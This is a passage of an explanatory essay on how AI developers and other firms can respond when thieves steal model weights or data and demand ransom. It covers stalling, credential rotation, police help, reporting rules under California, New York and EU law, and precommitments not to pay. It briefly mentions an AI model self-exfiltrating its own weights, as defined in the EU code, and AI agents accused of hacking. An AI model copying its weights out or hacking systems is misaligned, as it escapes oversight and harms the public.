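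A company that only wants time can ask questions, request proof or explain that its board has to meet, without naming a sum. Making offers is a riskier way to stall. The county that Kairos extorted made three offers and ended up paying $1 million. Its first offer showed that it was willing to pay, and the later ones showed that it had more money.

Stalling may get harder if more gangs use AI to negotiate, as the Israeli company's attackers did. The software can compare a victim's excuses with everything the victim said earlier, and thieves who realise the victim is stalling may publish what they stole sooner.

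Sometimes a company can get time without talking to the extortionists. INC Ransom gave Nvidia 21 days to respond, and *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says in its headline that the company's bosses "apparently aren't that bothered". If Nvidia is using the three weeks to check the files and warn its partners, it loses little by ignoring the group.

### Making the stolen files less useful

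Warning people early helps them protect themselves, and thieves can then no longer threaten to reveal that the breach happened. Coinbase told the public four days after receiving an extortion demand. When thieves take data from a supplier, the warning has to pass through several companies. Greig reported that Notion heard of the second Fireworks breach only nine days later and then had to publish its own notice. A developer could shorten this delay by requiring suppliers to report any suspected breach within a day, even if they don't yet know how serious it is.

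Replacing stolen credentials is the cheapest measure and often the most effective, as GMO showed when it asked trading companies to end customers' open sessions. It doesn't close other ways in, such as the cloud provider that criminals used to reach Fireworks a second time.

If thieves have a model that can break into computers, the developer can use its own copy to find the flaws they are likely to attack. The closest precedent is the theft of hacking tools from America's National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the tools in August 2016. Hardly anyone bid, and in April 2017 the group published some of the most powerful ones for free. Microsoft had fixed the main flaw they exploited a month earlier, reportedly because the NSA had warned it. But in May the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners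 hadn't installed the fix, including many in English hospitals.

The NSA's warning probably prevented a lot of harm, and it required no deal with the thieves. A stolen model would be harder to prepare for than a stolen tool, because the NSA knew which flaws its tools used, while a model can keep finding new ones.

Asking websites to remove copies works best in the first hours. After Meta's LLaMA weights leaked through BitTorrent in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, which took down a program for downloading them. That made the weights harder for casual users to find, but they kept spreading because BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other, so no single company hosted the files. Mensch seems to have thought removal pointless for Mistral's leaked model, an old one, and suggested that the person who had posted it credit Mistral. For a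 dangerous model, making copies harder to find for even a few days would be worthwhile, though it would stop few determined criminals.

### Going to the police

A developer can report the threat to the police, who may already have access to the gang's systems. In July 2022 the FBI secretly entered the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and stayed for seven months. It gave more than 300 victims the keys to their files, which saved them from $130 million in ransom demands. Only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported their attacks.

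Police can help even when thieves have only copied a company's files and a decryption key would be useless. They can seize the gang's servers, as they did with LockBit, tell the company that the gang no longer has the stolen data, or warn other targets. But police may want to keep an investigation secret when the company wants to warn its customers, so the company should agree with them early about what it can say and when.

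### Who must hear about stolen weights

Reporting laws for AI developers are based on the danger a model poses to the public, but under American state laws, the theft of a dangerous model is not enough on its own to require a report.

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer must warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but read literally, that duty also applies only to critical safety incidents. On that reading, a developer whose stolen model helps people make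 biological weapons would have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone until somebody was hurt.

The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that does more than $1 billion of damage. This would cover some attacks with a stolen model even if nobody was injured. It would not cover the $2 billion of monthly harm in the invented example if that harm came from many smaller attacks, or from criminals who directed the model themselves.

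New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The New York State Senate's original text required developers to report theft of weights whenever it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment adopting California's injury condition in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

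A narrow definition saves officials from reports about minor intrusions, and using the same definition in two states makes compliance easier. But officials can do the most for the public between the theft and the first attack, when the injury condition lets a developer keep them uninformed.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which the code defines as access to or transfer of the weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The deadline applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach. A lawyer could argue that a model that humans simply copied wasn't involved, though the definition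 suggests otherwise.

The first report must also say what the developer has done or intends to do in response, so a developer that planned to pay a ransom would presumably have to tell the EU's AI Office.

| Rule | When theft of weights triggers a report | Deadline | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | When it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe as the law defines it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
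| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | When an unauthorised person gets access to the weights or copies them | Five days | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by signing the code or in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. If thieves copied a signatory's weights in San Francisco and demanded money, the company might therefore have to report the theft to the Commission before telling California officials.

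In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, far less than a $50 million ransom.

A developer that hides a theft may break other rules. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could be illegal to pay for silence and then assure the public that a dangerous model is secure. The state has shown that it will sue AI developers. In November 2026, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), its attorney general sued OpenAI over hacking by the company's AI agents and accused it of stonewalling state investigations. *It’s the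 Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims, and they don't concern stolen weights.

A developer should be able to report a threat to state officials without making it public. According to CalMatters (2025), incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators may see redacted versions. The public is therefore also unlikely to learn from these reports that a developer paid.

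### What developers' frameworks cover

California requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's law will require the same. Because both laws define these incidents narrowly, a framework can satisfy them without explaining what the company would do if thieves stole a model and demanded a ransom.

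The best-known AI safety frameworks treat theft mainly as something to prevent. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required strong protection against most attackers trying to steal the weights of its more dangerous models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of the same year required stricter security once a model reached a "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels based on RAND's, and noted that one developer's precautions do society little good unless others take them too. None of the three stated whether the company would pay a ransom, and no leading developer appears to have published a rule on ransom payments since.

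Outside guidance mostly has the same gap. An outline by METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models, has a heading for readiness to respond to serious incidents. The EU code doesn't tell developers whether to pay, but it requires their frameworks to describe how governments influence decisions to develop or release a model. Developers could easily extend that description to decisions about a stolen model.

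Under the code, a developer's security should also withstand a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. FulcrumSec's two months inside Novo Nordisk would fit that description. But a gang expecting a $50 million ransom could afford to spend far more, so a developer that meets the standard could still be worth attacking if thieves think it will pay.

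In May 2026 a bill in the New York State Senate proposed minimum standards for developers' frameworks, with regulations due by July 2028. Regulators could use such standards to require developers to have a plan for ransom demands. The plan wouldn't have to be public, but it could deter extortionists only if they knew about it.

### Binding the company beforehand

A developer can easily publish a refusal policy and later abandon it. A chief executive who has said "we never pay" would face some embarrassment only if the payment became public. A board resolution is a little stronger because it takes the decision away from a frightened manager. The board can quickly reverse it, though, unless the company's charter requires a shareholder vote to do so, which would be too slow and too public for a secret payment. Directors also have a legal duty to use their judgement, and courts may not let them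 give it up entirely.

Insurance can make it expensive for a developer to break a promise not to pay. In May 2021 the insurer AXA said it would stop selling policies in France that reimbursed ransoms. A rich AI developer could afford a ransom without reimbursement, so a policy would need a stronger penalty, such as cancelling cover for the other costs of the breach if the company paid. Losing that cover might stop a company from paying after an ordinary theft, but probably not after the worst kind.

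A developer could also put money in trust and forfeit it to the victims of data theft if it ever paid an extortionist. This works only if someone can detect a payment, so the trust would need an outside auditor with access to the company's accounts and its negotiators.

A developer could promise in a government contract to make no payment over a dangerous model until officials had responded. This would commit it to consulting the government without deciding in advance whether to pay. Britain considered requiring notice before payment and then dropped the idea, but a company can still accept the duty voluntarily. Officials would need to answer within the thieves' deadline, so the developer and the government should choose contacts and rehearse before any theft.

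A firm commitment to refuse payment makes most sense for stolen source code and trade secrets, because the company bears most of the harm if the policy goes wrong. It is harder to defend for stolen private conversations, because the people who had them never agreed to the policy. If a dangerous model is stolen, a promise never to pay may be neither believable nor wise, and a duty to consult is probably the better commitment.

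### Who should decide when the harm is public

In 2026 the ransomware group Rhysida demanded €2 million from Berlin's government, which refused to pay. Rhysida then published data that reportedly included employees' details and highly sensitive emergency plans (Coker, 2026, *Rhysida Publishes Berlin Government Data After €2m Extortion Demand*). Publishing such plans could endanger people who had no part in the decision not to pay. But Berliners can question their government about the refusal and vote it out.

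The public has no such hold over an AI developer. The developer's board would have weak reasons to pay for the public's sake, but it might have strong reasons to pay for its own sake, and it might prefer to keep the theft secret. The board could not rely on any of these motives to judge what is best for everyone else.

Governments have better reasons than a developer to consider all the harm, and they can do more to reduce it, for example by asking intelligence agencies to find the thieves. But officials may care more about avoiding blame than preventing harm, or may care mainly about their own country when the victims live in many countries. Thieves who know that ministers will decide whether to pay might also launch a small attack to frighten them.

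A government is probably the better judge of whether to pay over a dangerous model, provided it hears of the theft at once and explains its decision afterwards. The developer should keep control of measures that don't need permission, such as cancelling keys and warning customers. If the stolen files are private conversations, the decision belongs less to officials and more to the people in those files. A company can't poll millions of users during a 72-hour deadline, but it could ask a panel of them beforehand what they would want and publish the answer.
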